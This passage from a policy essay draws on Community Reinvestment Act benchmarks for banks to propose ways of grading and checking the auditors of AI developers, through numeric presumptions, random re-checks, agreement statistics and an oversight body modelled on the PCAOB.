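NCRC's *The Proposed 2026 CRA Rollbacks* says that regulators would set a community development benchmark of 0.625 per cent of a bank's Tier 1 capital, its core financial reserves. The benchmark would not decide the rating, but banks that met it could get credit for projects outside their own areas. The agencies also describe it as roughly the least a bank could do without being rated Needs to Improve, and NCRC fears that banks will treat this minimum as a target. NCRC calculates that 69 large banks now lend and invest about $102 billion a year in community development, and that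 the benchmark would require only $14.8 billion.

The gap shows how low the benchmark is, but it does not mean that banks will cut their activity by 85 per cent. They already far exceed the benchmark under rules that set no minimum figure, and some of the activity is profitable. But a bank that now does extra because it is unsure what examiners want would have less reason to do so under a precise benchmark. A vague standard can therefore lead cautious firms to do more than a precise one would.

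The proposal also offers banks a way to get certainty without a numerical grade. A bank could ask its regulator in advance whether a particular loan or investment would count, according to Cooley's *OCC and FDIC Jointly Propose Changes to Community Reinvestment Act Regulations*. A developer could similarly ask in advance whether a planned safety test would count.

Auditors of AI developers could already count some things, such as the share of models that staff tested before release. But each developer releases so few models that a threshold is easy to manipulate. Larkmoor tested three of four models on time, or 75 per cent. If the law required 80 per cent, Larkmoor could pass by releasing a fifth, trivial model and testing it on time. Comparing developers with their peers would not work well either, because one unusual company can shift the average of a dozen.

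A compromise would be to base the initial grade on a number. If a developer tested 95 per cent of its models on time, the auditor would presume substantial compliance and would have to explain in the report any decision to grade higher or lower. The study of rotating bank examiners supports this approach, since moderate limits on examiners' discretion made their ratings more informative.

### Checking the auditors

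Even a well-designed grade depends on the auditor who gives it. Re-grading, in which a second auditor independently grades the same case, is the most promising safeguard when there are few firms, as long as the second auditor repeats parts of the audit as well as its conclusion. If regulators re-graded three of twelve reports a year, they would learn about three conclusions. Suppose instead that each audit consists of 40 checks, such as whether staff ran a test on time or whether an access control worked, and that a second team repeats ten of them at random. If the first auditor had wrongly passed eight of the 40, the second team would have a 92 per cent chance of repeating at least one of them. Across twelve developers, it would repeat 120 checks a year.

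Those 120 results can show whether auditors are lenient. Suppose the auditors passed 111 of the checks and the second team passed 104, and that the two agreed on 109. They agreed 91 per cent of the time, but with so many passes they would have agreed on about 81 per cent by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

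Here κ is about 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The direction of the disagreements matters more, and the auditor was more generous in nine of the eleven. If both teams were equally strict, the auditor would be more generous in at least nine of eleven only about 3 per cent of the time. Checks on the same company are not fully independent, so the real evidence would be somewhat weaker, but still far stronger than any evidence twelve overall findings could provide.

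Regulators could also publish how often each auditor passes its clients. For banks, such comparisons exposed large differences between regional offices, because each office had dozens of ratings. An auditor with three AI developers as clients would produce only three findings a year. If a fifth of developers deserved to fail, an honest auditor would still pass all three about half the time. The chance of an honest auditor passing every client would not drop below 5 per cent until the 14th pass in a row, which would take nearly five years. Even then, the auditor might have attracted careful clients. An auditor who worried about looking lenient could also fail one client a year for show, in effect grading on a curve. Publishing the number of deviations each auditor reports would give readers more data and auditors less reason to fail a client for show.

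Checking grades against later incidents would take even longer. Suppose auditors pass ten developers a year and fail two, and the chance of a serious incident in the following year is 5 per cent for those that passed and 20 per cent for those that failed. After ten years, the expected totals would be five incidents in 100 cases among those that passed and four in 20 among those that failed. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in the same direction, about one time in 25. So it would take a decade to find modest statistical evidence that the grades predicted incidents, and by then both the models and the auditing methods would have changed. A review of what the last auditor wrote, however, can be done after a single incident.

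Since real failures are rare, regulators could also test auditors on artificial ones. They could give every auditor the same file on a fictional developer, with known lapses hidden in it, and count how many each auditor finds. This would measure skill well, even with only four auditors. It would be a weaker test of leniency, because an auditor who recognises the exercise has no client to please.

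To run these checks and act on the results, Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. It would be a non-profit whose standards need final approval from the government, and it could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation. They also propose several tiers of accreditation with special endorsements, so that, for example, an auditor might qualify to examine a company's security but not its tests for biological risks. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor.

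When there are few firms, such a body would be more useful than published statistics, because it could read auditors' working papers and repeat their checks. But it would also face the problems it was meant to solve. Its staff would come from the same small pool of experts as the auditors and developers. It might also never withdraw an auditor's accreditation, because if only four firms could audit frontier developers, banning one would remove a quarter of the supply and leave its clients without an auditor. The body would therefore need milder penalties, such as repeating more of a weak auditor's checks at the auditor's expense, publishing criticisms, or barring the auditor from new clients for a year.

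The body would also need funding that does not depend on the goodwill of auditors or developers. Of the funders that Brundage and colleagues suggest for independent checks on audits, insurers have the most useful motive, because an insurer that covers a developer's losses will lose money if an audit misses a danger that causes them.
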